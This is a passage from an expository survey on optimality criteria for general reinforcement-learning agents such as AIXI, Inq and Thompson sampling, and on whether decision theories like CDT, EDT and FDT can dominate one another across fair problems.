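Both Pareto tests judge a policy by its value at the start of the interaction. Most of the proposed alternatives require an agent to eventually do about as well as it could if it knew its environment, whichever environment in the class is the real one. This requirement does not refer to a prior, and many policies fail it. For example, an agent that always presses left fails because it never improves in an environment that rewards only the right button.

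The *optimal value* after a history is the highest value that any policy could achieve from that point on. An agent's *shortfall* is the optimal value minus the value of the agent's policy. Both values count only future rewards, whose discount factors are rescaled to add up to 1. Without this rescaling, every shortfall would shrink to zero simply because later rewards count for less.

### Self-optimising policies

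Besides the Pareto theorem, Hutter's 2002 paper contains a theorem about long-run performance. Hutter calls a policy *self-optimising* in a class of environments if its shortfall approaches zero in every environment of the class. Under the theorem, if any policy is self-optimising in a class, so is the Bayes-optimal policy for every full-support prior.

The main step of the proof is short. Suppose some policy has a shortfall of at most Δ in every environment. Its weighted average shortfall is then also at most Δ. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest weighted average value, so its weighted average shortfall can't be larger. Since no shortfall is negative, the shortfall in a single environment ν, multiplied by the weight w(ν), is at most Δ as well. Therefore

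shortfall in ν ≤ Δ / w(ν).

If ν has a weight of 0.01 and the other policy comes within Δ = 0.0001 of the optimum in every environment, the Bayes-optimal policy comes within 0.01 of the optimum in ν. This bound goes to zero as Δ does, however small the weight.

The theorem is useful only for classes in which a self-optimising policy exists. Hutter's main example is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes. In a *Markov decision process*, the probabilities of the next observation depend only on the current observation and the action. Hutter calls the process *ergodic* if some policy visits every state again and again, so the agent can always recover from a mistake. An agent with a lifespan of a million steps could act at random for the first 10,000 (1% of its life), estimate the probabilities from the results, and then follow the best policy for those estimates. If the agent lived longer,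 the same random phase would take up a smaller share of its life.

With discounted rewards, the agent must also plan further ahead as it ages. If it always plans the same number of steps ahead, a dogmatic prior can lock it into a bad policy even in this class, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*.

No policy is self-optimising in the class of all computable environments, because some mistakes there are permanent. Suppose an agent can stay where it is, for a reward of 1/2 per step, or go through a one-way door. In one environment, the door leads to a garden, where the agent gets a reward of 1 per step. In another, it leads to a pit, where the agent gets 0 per step whatever it does. An agent that stays outside can't learn which environment it is in.

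Suppose the agent is still outside, and let d be the expected share of the remaining discount weight that it will spend there. The agent's value is 1 − d/2 if the door leads to the garden, where the optimum is 1, and d/2 if it leads to the pit, where the optimum is 1/2. The shortfalls, d/2 and (1 − d)/2, add up to 1/2, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more, however long the agent has waited.

### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

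A self-optimising policy must do well after every history, including those its own choices would never produce. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) requires good performance only on the histories that the policy itself produces. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if its shortfall on those histories approaches zero in every environment of the class. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if its average shortfall so far approaches zero, so it can still make serious mistakes as long as they become rare.

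For example, suppose one arm of a bandit gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3. An agent pulls the worse arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the better arm otherwise. It pulls the worse arm only 11 times in the first 1,024 steps, and its average shortfall goes to zero. But if each reward counts half as much as the one before, its shortfall is at least 1/6 whenever it pulls the worse arm. It keeps doing so forever, so its behaviour meets the weak standard in this environment but not the strong one.

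According to Lattimore and Hutter, Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it isn't, whichever full-support prior it uses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* nevertheless attributes AIXI's failure to badly chosen priors.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

The proof in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses an environment with a safe action, which always gives a reward of 1/2, and an exploratory action, which sends the agent down a corridor with no reward. The later the agent enters, the longer the corridor, so the agent loses almost all its remaining value by walking through it.

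Suppose AIXI entered the corridor infinitely often. At each entry, the true value of its policy would be close to zero. A Bayesian agent eventually learns to predict the value of its own policy, so at late entries AIXI would also expect a value close to zero. But it still gives the true environment at least the original weight w, and the safe action yields 1/2 there, so it must expect at least w/2 from its best plan. This contradiction shows that AIXI must stop entering after some step. Now take an environment that is the same up to that step, but in which the exploratory action yields a reward of 1 at every step from then on. AIXI will never discover this, so its shortfall will be 1/2 forever.

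Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with numbers. A safe button always pays 1/2. A second button pays nothing until some unknown step, and 1 from then on. The agent gives a probability of 1/2 to the second button never paying, and a probability of 1/4 to its paying from the start. Each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Trying the second button once at the start is worth

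0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

compared with 0.5 for never trying it. The agent therefore explores.

If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the button will ever pay is only 1/103. Another attempt is then worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455,

so the agent never tries again. If the button starts paying at step 200, the agent gets half the available reward for the rest of its life.

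This agent fails even the weak standard, but it's hard to say what it did wrong. It had good evidence that the second button was useless, and it could expect to lose more than it gained from another attempt. Cohen and colleagues themselves call it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when it judges the risk too great.

### Which guarantees are possible

Lattimore and Hutter also showed that no deterministic policy can meet the strong standard in the class of all computable environments, at least if the discount factors are computable. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives none. A strongly optimal agent must stop pressing down for long stretches after some step T, since each stretch lowers its value by a fixed share. A second environment is identical until T, but a long enough run of downs after T makes "down" give a reward of 1 from then on. The agent never completes such a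 run, so its shortfall never drops below 1/4.

They write in their abstract that "no agent" can satisfy the strong standard, but their proof requires a step T fixed in advance, and an agent that randomises may not have one. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) use this in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. If an agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, that probability goes to zero, but the agent never stops exploring, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum.

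Lattimore and Hutter obtained mixed results for the weak standard. No computable deterministic policy meets it, because for each such policy there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent departs from the policy, and 0 otherwise. These environments are the reverse of the buddy environments that let every policy pass the Pareto test.

Under some discount functions, no deterministic policy can meet the weak standard either. If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), half of the remaining weight at step t lies beyond step 2t, so the agent has to plan about as many steps ahead as it has already taken. To check everything that matters, it would repeatedly have to explore for that long, which would keep its average from meeting the standard.

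With a constant discount factor such as 0.9 per step, the weak standard is achievable in all computable deterministic environments. Lattimore and Hutter's agent normally acts as if the first environment on a list of these that is consistent with its history were real. At step n it starts a burst of random actions with probability 1/n, and the burst lasts about log n steps. In its first million steps it starts about fourteen bursts, none much longer than twenty steps, and the share of its time spent exploring shrinks toward zero. But it never stops starting new bursts, and they keep getting longer, so any short sequence of actions that would expose a mistake eventually comes up by chance. No program can run this agent, because no program can always find the first consistent environment on the list.

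### Agents that explore on purpose

Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) explores less crudely than random bursts do. It estimates how much the agent could learn by exploring, measured by the expected change in its probabilities for the different environments. If this exceeds a threshold, which falls over time, the agent follows the most informative policy for one *effective horizon*, the number of steps ahead that contain nearly all the remaining discount weight. Otherwise it takes the Bayes-optimal action for one step. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, even in random environments, provided that the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

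The agent Inq, from the 2019 paper by Cohen and colleagues, is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments if its effective horizon stays bounded. It considers exploratory expeditions of every length, and the more it expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to take the next step. Because it decides at each step whether to continue, it never commits to a long expedition that would sacrifice a lot of reward. With a suitable prior, there is only a finite amount to learn about which environment it is in, so the probability of exploring goes to zero.

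Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is simpler. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment for an effective horizon, and then draws again. It learns from an overly optimistic draw because the rewards are lower than expected. It may learn nothing from an overly pessimistic one, but later draws will include better candidates. Leike and co-authors proved in 2016 that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal *in mean*, meaning its expected shortfall approaches zero in every environment of the class. The result requires no condition on the discount factors.

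Thompson sampling doesn't meet the strong standard. An unlucky draw can commit the agent to a plan of several steps, and such draws become less likely but never stop. Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* leaves open whether it is, since neither the weak standard nor optimality in mean implies the other.

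An agent can lose a lot of reward by meeting these guarantees. Suppose one arm of a bandit always gives a reward of 0.99, and among 1,000 other arms, one always gives 1 and the rest always give 0. If all 1,000 are equally likely to be the best one, a Bayes-optimal agent with a discount factor of 0.9 pulls the first arm forever and loses 0.01 per step. Thompson sampling tries about 500 arms on average before it finds the best one, so it loses about 500 even if it pulls each only once. The Bayes-optimal agent takes 50,000 steps to lose that much. Only Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal here, but it is the worse choice for an agent that will run for a thousand steps.

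Asymptotic optimality places no limit on how badly an agent behaves over any finite period. An agent could waste its first billion steps and still be asymptotically optimal. A guarantee about how soon the shortfall becomes small would be better, but none is possible for all computable environments.

### Counting as optimal at the bottom of a pit

Suppose an agent goes through the one-way door at step 10 and lands in the pit. It gets 0 forever, but no policy leads out, so the optimal value from then on is also 0. The agent's shortfall is therefore 0, and from then on it is optimal by the strong standard. Lattimore and Hutter noted this problem in 2011 and thought it unavoidable for learning agents in environments where mistakes can be permanent.

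An agent that stays outside forever fails the standard. It does as well as possible if the door leads to the pit, but if the door leads to the garden, its shortfall is 1/2 forever. Every asymptotically optimal agent must therefore eventually go through the door, even if it is 99% sure of the pit and so expects 0.01 from going through and 0.5 from staying. A Thompson sampler with these beliefs has a 1% chance of drawing the garden each time it samples, and it goes through when it does. Staying outside doesn't change its beliefs, so it has a 63% chance of going through within a hundred draws and is certain to go through eventually.

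*Regret* does reflect the fall. An agent's regret over m steps is the expected total undiscounted reward of the best policy for its environment, minus that of its own policy. Suppose m is 1,000. If the door leads to the pit, the best policy is to stay outside and collect 500. The agent that goes through at step 10 collects 4.5, so its regret is 495.5. If the door leads to the garden, its regret is only 4.5, because it spent nine steps outside.

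A natural requirement is that regret grow more slowly than m, so that the average loss per step goes to zero. No policy meets this requirement in both environments. Whenever the agent goes through the door, its regrets in the two environments add up to m/2, so at least one of them is m/4 or more.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* therefore restricts the requirement to *recoverable* environments. An environment is recoverable if an agent that behaves as badly as possible for a long time and then switches to the best policy can expect almost the same value from then on as if it had followed the best policy all along. In a recoverable environment, any agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean, including Thompson sampling, has regret that grows more slowly than m, given some conditions on the discount factors.

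Recovering from a mistake generally helps only agents that plan far ahead. If a mistake takes 100 steps to undo, an agent that plans 10 steps ahead loses nearly everything it cares about, while one that plans 10,000 steps ahead loses about 1%. The theorem is therefore most useful for agents whose effective horizon grows.

### Why exploration can be ruinous

The 2020 paper by Cohen and colleagues extends the problem from one door to every danger that an agent keeps encountering. They assume that the real environment has no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings almost the maximum reward forever. They then prove that for any event (they have in mind the agent's destruction), a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause it or lose access to it.

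The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying everything it can. Suppose it tries some computable course of action exactly seven times, although the opportunity keeps coming back. Another computable environment is identical until the eighth attempt, which brings the maximum reward forever. The agent can't tell the two environments apart and must do well in both, so it has to try an eighth time. By the same argument, it must try a ninth time, and so on.

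If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving a hundred attempts is at most 37%, and a thousand at most about 1 in 23,000. The agent can escape destruction only if the opportunities stop coming. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that no longer has these opportunities "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world that could no longer destroy itself would probably have lost many other abilities. The word doesn't fit every case, since an agent that had made its surroundings perfectly safe would also count. A similar theorem holds for weakly optimal agents.

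An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump from a great height to find out whether doing so would enable it to fly. One of the authors wondered about this as a child. He thought it unlikely that he would fly and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

They propose the more modest standard of doing at least as well as a mentor in the long run. Their agent, Mentee, explores only by letting the mentor choose, and it does so less and less often. If the mentor never goes through the one-way door, exploring will never take Mentee through it either. But when Mentee isn't exploring, it maximises expected reward under its own beliefs, so it would still walk into the pit if its prior strongly favoured the garden. The standard also requires a trustworthy mentor, and an agent that meets the standard may be no better than its mentor.

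The table compares these standards with the Pareto test for the class of all computable environments.

| Standard | Depends on a prior? | Trivial? | Achievable? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | No | Yes | Yes, by every policy | Excludes nothing |
| Balanced Pareto optimality | Yes | Not for most priors | Yes, by AIXI with the same prior | Bad policies pass under bad priors |
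| Self-optimising | No | No | No, only in narrower classes | Some mistakes are permanent |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | No | No | Yes, by Inq with a bounded horizon | Requires entering traps |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | No | No | Yes, by BayesExp if its horizon grows slowly | Requires entering traps |
| Asymptotic optimality in mean | No | No | Yes, by Thompson sampling | Requires entering traps |
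| Regret that grows more slowly than m | No | No | No, only in recoverable environments | Some mistakes are permanent |
| Matching a mentor | No, but on the mentor | No | Yes, by Mentee with a bounded horizon | Needs a good mentor |

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* concludes that, of the standards it considers, only asymptotic optimality is objective, achievable and not trivial. That is correct for this class, but the door example shows that this is little reason to use the standard as a guide to action. A sensible agent would want to know how likely the pit is before going through, and that again depends on the prior.

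### Recent work

Researchers have since proved long-run guarantees for more agents. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI, which predicts its future reward directly instead of modelling the environment. AIQI is *asymptotically ε-optimal*, meaning its shortfall eventually stays within a small tolerance ε. The proof assumes that the agent's prior gives some weight to the truth. The paper also proves that Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that is uncertain about its own policy, is asymptotically ε-optimal, and it drops the special assumptions of an earlier proof.

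The tolerance doesn't make traps any safer. An agent with a permitted shortfall of 0.1 must still go through the one-way door, because staying outside would mean a shortfall of 0.5 if the garden is real.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which extends AIXI to goals other than reward, notes that objective optimality is hard to prove for agents meant to succeed in a vast range of environments.

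### Agents inside their environment

All these standards treat the agent and its environment as separate. Nothing that happens can change the agent's policy, and the environment responds only to the agent's actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare such an agent to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect the game to be running their brain. A real machine is part of the world it acts in, which can change or destroy the machinery that chooses its actions.

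The most direct way to put AIXI inside its environment is to have it predict its own actions by the same rules it uses to predict everything else. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent *joint AIXI*. Its hypotheses are about the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so its own actions count as evidence about which hypothesis is true.

Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about which hypothesis is true, and this can change which action is best. Suppose it considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, it presses left 90% of the time and every reward is 1. Under the second, it presses left 10% of the time and every reward is 0. Neither button affects the reward under either hypothesis. But pressing left raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 90%, and pressing right lowers it to 10%, so joint AIXI expects 0.9 from pressing left and 0.1 from pressing right. The original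 AIXI doesn't treat its actions as evidence, so it expects 0.5 from either button. Each agent maximises expected reward by its own calculation, so a standard that refers to "the best policy" has to specify which calculation to use.

Joint AIXI's ability to learn is also in doubt. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment in which the reward always equals the action, 0 or 1. For some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the whole sequence of correct rewards falls to zero, whereas for the original AIXI it stays above a fixed positive number. Joint AIXI might never choose those actions, however. Rescaling the predicted probabilities so that they add up to 1 fixes the problem for all deterministic environments, but Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it works for random ones.

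Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of *reflective AIXI*, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed. The original AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so it can't include an exact copy of itself among its hypotheses. In reflective AIXI, the agent and its candidate environments have access to the same idealised device, a reflective oracle, which puts them at the same level of computability. The agent can then learn about a world that contains agents like itself. But it still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat a chance to improve its own program.

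Orseau and Ring's most radical model reduces the agent to a string of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment. The environment can overwrite those bits at any step, so there may be no fixed policy to compare with others. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this model assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence.

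## Whether one decision theory can dominate another across problems

In the two-button example, joint AIXI prefers the left button because pressing it is evidence of high rewards, although neither button affects the rewards. Philosophers have argued about choices like this since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. Some want to settle the argument by comparing the results of different *decision theories*, which are general procedures that take an agent's situation, beliefs and goals and recommend an action. They compare these theories across many problems, much as the Pareto test compares policies across many environments.

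*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the usual version of Newcomb's problem. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in B if she expected the agent to one-box, and left B empty otherwise.

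### Two sets of columns

A payoff table for this problem can have either of two pairs of columns.

| Choice | B is full | B is empty | Prediction is right | Prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Two-boxing dominates with the first pair, since it pays $1,000 more in each column, but neither choice dominates with the second. If the predictor never made mistakes, we could remove the last column, and one-boxing would dominate.

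Some ways of drawing columns are wrong. Somebody deciding whether to lock a bicycle could use the columns "stolen" and "not stolen". Leaving it unlocked saves a little effort in both, so it dominates locking it, but this is a bad argument because the lock affects whether the bicycle is stolen. Greene (2018) points out in *Success-First Decision Theories* that dominance arguments apply only if the states are independent of the available acts. Causal theorists take independence to mean that the acts don't affect the states, while evidential theorists take it to mean that the acts aren't evidence about the states.

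The contents of B meet the first condition but not the second. The accuracy of the prediction meets the second, because the prediction is 99% likely to be right whatever the agent does. It fails the first, because once the predictor has made the prediction, the agent's choice makes it right or wrong.

The framework in the earlier sections does not cover Newcomb's problem. In that framework, an environment responds only to an agent's actions, but Newcomb's predictor has examined the agent beforehand and responds to its policy. If we allow such an environment and compare whole policies, one-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing has an expected value of $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000.

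Even some defenders of two-boxing distrust the dominance argument for it. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells offer counterexamples to the causal dominance principle behind that argument and defend two-boxing on other grounds.

### Causal, evidential and functional decision theory

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) recommends the action that would be the best news. Leaving the $1,000 behind would be better news than taking it, because it would mean that B is almost certainly full, so EDT recommends one-boxing. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) evaluates an action only by what it would cause. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in B, so CDT recommends two-boxing.

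Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third theory, *functional decision theory* (FDT). It treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function and recommends the output with the best results, counting its effects everywhere the function is computed. They compare the agent and the predictor's model of it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum. If the agent's function had a different output, the prediction would have been different too, so FDT recommends one-boxing.

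FDT and EDT disagree about the smoking lesion problem, in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and causes cancer in 99% of those who have it. Only 1% of people without the lesion get cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. Standard EDT recommends abstaining, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. CDT and FDT recommend smoking, because abstaining doesn't prevent cancer. Some versions of EDT smoke, but according to Yudkowsky and Soares they also two-box.

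CDT and EDT both do badly in a problem about blackmail. The blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing both her and her victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays her $1,000. She predicts the victim's response perfectly and runs the program only if the victim would pay. Once it is running, CDT and EDT recommend paying. FDT recommends refusing, so an agent that follows it is never blackmailed.

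| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, expected winnings | $11,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Smoking lesion, gain from the choice | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Blackmail | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $0 |

FDT dominates both CDT and EDT on these three problems, but the people who devised FDT also picked the problems. CDT and EDT each beat the other once.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a more expensive mistake for EDT. There is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost an investor $150 million. A researcher who knows whether it will happen, and can predict the investor perfectly, sends a letter asking for $100 million in just two cases: there is no scandal and the investor will pay, or there is a scandal and the investor will refuse. Paying after receiving the letter is therefore proof that there is no scandal, so EDT recommends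 it. This policy has an expected loss of 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million, compared with 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million for always refusing.

### Which problems are fair

No decision theory can do best in every problem, because a problem can reward agents for using a particular theory. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a rule that always chooses the action that comes first in the alphabet. It does terribly in most problems, but very well if a predictor pays only the agents that follow it. They accept that "no one decision theory outperforms all others in all settings" and restrict the comparison to fair problems. They hope for what could be called *problem-class dominance*, where a theory matches or beats every rival in every problem of some class.

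The result then depends on what counts as fair, and the definitions differ.

- Yudkowsky, in *Fair problem class*, calls a class of problems fair if payoffs depend only on agents' "choices and policies", and not directly on their algorithms. Paying $10 for choosing X is fair. Paying $10 for choosing X only if the agent chose it for alphabetical reasons is unfair.
- Yudkowsky and Soares require that the agent's beliefs be accurate and that the outcome depend only on its behaviour "in the dilemma at hand".
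- Greene requires problems to be *theory-extensional*, which means that the conditions for reward and punishment make no essential reference to the agent's decision theory.

Newcomb's problem is fair under all of these, since the predictor cares only about whether the agent will one-box and not about why.

The blackmail problem is less clearly fair. An agent that follows FDT never receives a demand, because of how it would respond to one. The problem is therefore fair only if "behaviour" includes what the agent would do in situations that don't arise. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal, and in the version he quotes, the definition covers the agent's "actual and counterfactual" behaviour. Without the word "counterfactual", it is doubtful that FDT's best results come from fair problems.

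Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT "does appear to be superior" to CDT and EDT in all fair problems, and that they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which it loses. They do not claim to have proved this, and they concede that fairness still lacks a satisfactory formal definition.

Soares and Fallenstein make a narrower claim and do not define fairness. They compare agents that choose a whole policy in advance with agents that choose an action after seeing the evidence. The first kind can always adopt the policy that the second kind would have followed, but not vice versa. They conclude that choosing policies does better whenever the two methods differ. This argument is sound if we judge the methods by their expected results before the evidence arrives.

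They also report a game in which updateless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, does badly. A person and a computer agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The person has heard that the agent is a superb predictor and writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1. A stubborn agent known for always writing 5 would have got $5 against the same person. The game seems fair because the payments depend only on the two numbers, yet the better predictor gets less.

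### What a fair problem can punish

Fairness limits what payoffs may depend on, but it does not limit which choices they reward. A short derivation shows how little it excludes.

For any policy that at some point does something sensible, such as looking before crossing a road, we can swap the rewards in its buddy environment for that point. The environment then gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent looks, and 1 forever if it does anything else. Both versions are fair, even though the new one gives less reward for looking, because agents that make the same choices get the same rewards, whatever their reasons. A class that contains every fair environment therefore contains a buddy for every policy, so by Leike and Hutter's proof no policy is dominated in that class, including one that never looks.

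Fairness alone therefore can't make dominance a useful test of decision theories. Yudkowsky and Soares also require accurate beliefs, so the test's usefulness depends on what that condition means. If it means that agents know which environment they are in, they will look only where looking helps them. If it means that their probabilities match the real chances, as Greene proposes, then we are comparing theories by their average results under those chances rather than by the plain Pareto test.

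Even an agent that knows everything about its situation can lose in a fair problem. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) shows how to build such a problem for any theory X. The agent may take only one of two boxes. It knows that the transparent box holds $1,000, and that the opaque box is empty if X permits taking it and holds $2,000 otherwise.

If X permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, and anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If X permits only the opaque box, its followers get nothing, and anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000. If X permits both, the opaque box is empty, and a theory that always recommends the transparent box does at least as well as X and perhaps better.

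Let X be FDT. The opaque box would be empty if FDT recommended it, so FDT recommends the transparent box and its followers get $1,000. An agent that follows CDT can work this out, so it takes the opaque box and gets $2,000. FDT therefore cannot dominate CDT in any class that includes this problem. Randomising doesn't prevent X's followers from doing worse than other agents. Suppose there are ten boxes, with a prize in the one that X is least likely to choose. A follower of X wins at most one time in ten, while an agent that picks that box always wins.

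In Skalse's problem, the organiser can fill the boxes without knowing which theory the agent follows, and everyone who takes the same box gets the same amount, so agents are not rewarded simply for following a particular theory. The problem is also harder to dismiss than Newcomb's, where a causal theorist can say that one-boxers get rich because the predictor gives them better options. Here all agents have the same options, and the organiser doesn't have to predict anyone.

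In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares mention a similar game in which anyone who acts like a copy of an FDT agent is punished. They call it intuitively unfair and suggest comparing FDT's result in it with CDT's result in the matching game, where anyone who acts like a copy of a CDT agent is punished. This comparison seems reasonable, but they don't know how to find the matching game in general. By their own definition, the original game is fair because the outcome depends only on behaviour.

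Another way out, which Skalse considers, is that two agents may face different problems even when the boxes and everything they see are the same. If the agents know which theories they follow, they can predict their own choices, so they have different beliefs when they decide. But treating these as different problems would also rule out some comparisons in Newcomb's problem. A one-boxer and a two-boxer who can predict their own choices have different beliefs about B, so the one-boxer's million would no longer show that one theory had done better than the other on the same problem.

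One could also say that X is right to recommend the transparent box, because its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. Skalse finds this plausible but awkward. The CDT agent who takes the opaque box is surely not making a mistake, so the rational choice would depend on the theory one already follows.

### What counts as doing better

Even if everyone agreed on a class of problems, they would still have to agree on how to measure success, and in Newcomb's problem, which decision theory does best depends on the measure.

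The disagreement is sharpest when both boxes are transparent. Suppose that, whatever they see, 100 agents take one box and 100 take both. The predictor is right about 99 agents in each group. The results are as follows.

| Agents | Average for all 100 | Average if B is full | Average if B is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | $990,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxers | $11,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

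One-boxers are far richer on average, but two-boxers are $1,000 ahead both among agents looking at a full box and among agents looking at an empty one. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz uses this case to argue that CDT agents do better in an obvious sense, since they get more out of any situation they are in. FDT agents do better in another sense, because they end up in better situations.

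Greene describes the choice of measure as a choice of experiment. One experiment varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, and it favours two-boxing. Another lets the prediction vary and records the average payoff to people who perform each act, and it favours one-boxing in the original problem. A third varies the agent's decision theory early enough for the predictor to notice, and it favours one-boxing even when both boxes are transparent.

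Averages alone can mislead, as the smoking lesion shows. Suppose everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. The average smoker ends up with $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000, and the average abstainer with $990,000. These are the same averages as for two-boxers and one-boxers in Newcomb's problem. Yet a smoker who gave up would lose $1,000. Smoking does better in both Greene's first and third experiments, because neither the act nor the theory affects the lesion.

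Each experiment suits one of the theories, because CDT evaluates an act by holding the prediction fixed, and EDT does something close to recording averages. Knowing which experiment is right would nearly settle which theory to follow, so choosing a measure of performance looks about as hard as choosing a decision theory. This makes "FDT outperforms CDT" weaker evidence for FDT than it sounds.

A similar difficulty arises over who the agent is. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two psychological twins in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Twins who follow CDT both defect, and twins who follow FDT both cooperate. If the agent is one person in one room, the other twin is part of the surroundings. If the agent is the function that both twins compute, it is in both rooms and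 can choose only between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. One might say that the two theories are then being applied to different problems, so comparing their followers' winnings proves nothing.

That goes too far. A theory that treated all brothers as a single agent would also do well among brothers who happened to think alike, but it would cooperate with a brother known to defect, which is a mistake about the facts. FDT makes no such mistake about an exact twin. Cases where people are only somewhat alike are harder, and no one has yet given a precise account of how FDT should handle them.

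Greene still thinks that success is the right test. Bad luck, false beliefs and weak abilities can all keep people from their goals, but it would be odd if being rational did too. If two agents have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, the one that tends to do better should count as more rational. Causal theorists often answer that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. Greene replies that the predictor rewards people for being predicted to one-box, not for being predicted to be irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares object that the dispute is about whether one-boxing is rational.

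Greene thinks that a problem that penalizes agents just for following a particular theory doesn't count against that theory, just as poisoning everyone who takes a flu treatment wouldn't show that the treatment doesn't work. But Greene doubts that any theory is best in every fair problem, and so defends success only as a way of judging theories within a given problem, which is a much weaker claim than dominance across a class of problems.

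A variant of an old story about Death supports Greene's side. Death can predict perfectly whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo, and will be waiting there. For $1, the man can buy a truly random coin that would give him an even chance of escaping. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, CDT recommends declining, because it treats Death's location as independent of the man's choice, which implies that he already has at least an even chance without the coin. Half of the people who buy the coin survive, and everyone who declines it dies. Greene suggests causal theorists could reply that the man has to break a tie between the two cities somehow, and the coin is the better way to break it.

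Schwarz is willing to count the effects of an agent's dispositions, and imagines an engineer who wants to build an agent that will do well over its whole life. Even so, the engineer need not choose FDT, because a CDT agent with enough pride to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer would be just as safe from blackmail. Changing what an agent cares about does little to answer how it should pursue the goals it has, but it does weaken the argument from practical success.

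Schwarz also describes a case in which FDT agents seem to do worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He is very glad to exist, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. A CDT agent in the same position stays childless and is happier. A defender of FDT could object that both men in this comparison have fathers who followed FDT. If each father had followed his son's theory, the CDT agent would probably not exist. Greene would set the case aside, because no decision procedure the son adopts can affect his father. Greene says that if a prediction was made before an agent was born, the experiment tests whatever produced the agent rather than the agent's own rationality.

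Schwarz concludes that the relevant notion of fairness is "tailored to FDT". A causal theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the outcome depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. An evidential theorist can read "depends" as a matter of evidence, and EDT will then often do better than its rivals. Schwarz would prefer to test theories across a wide range of problems, regardless of how the agents got into them. He thinks that selfish CDT agents would generally win, but admits that this can't be proved from neutral premises either.

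### When the choice affects the state

The statisticians did not have this problem because their choice of rule did not affect the state. The share of defective goods in Wald's batch, for example, is the same whichever rule the buyer uses. When a choice can affect the state, switching to a dominating option can make things worse, which undermines one of the main arguments for using probabilities at all.

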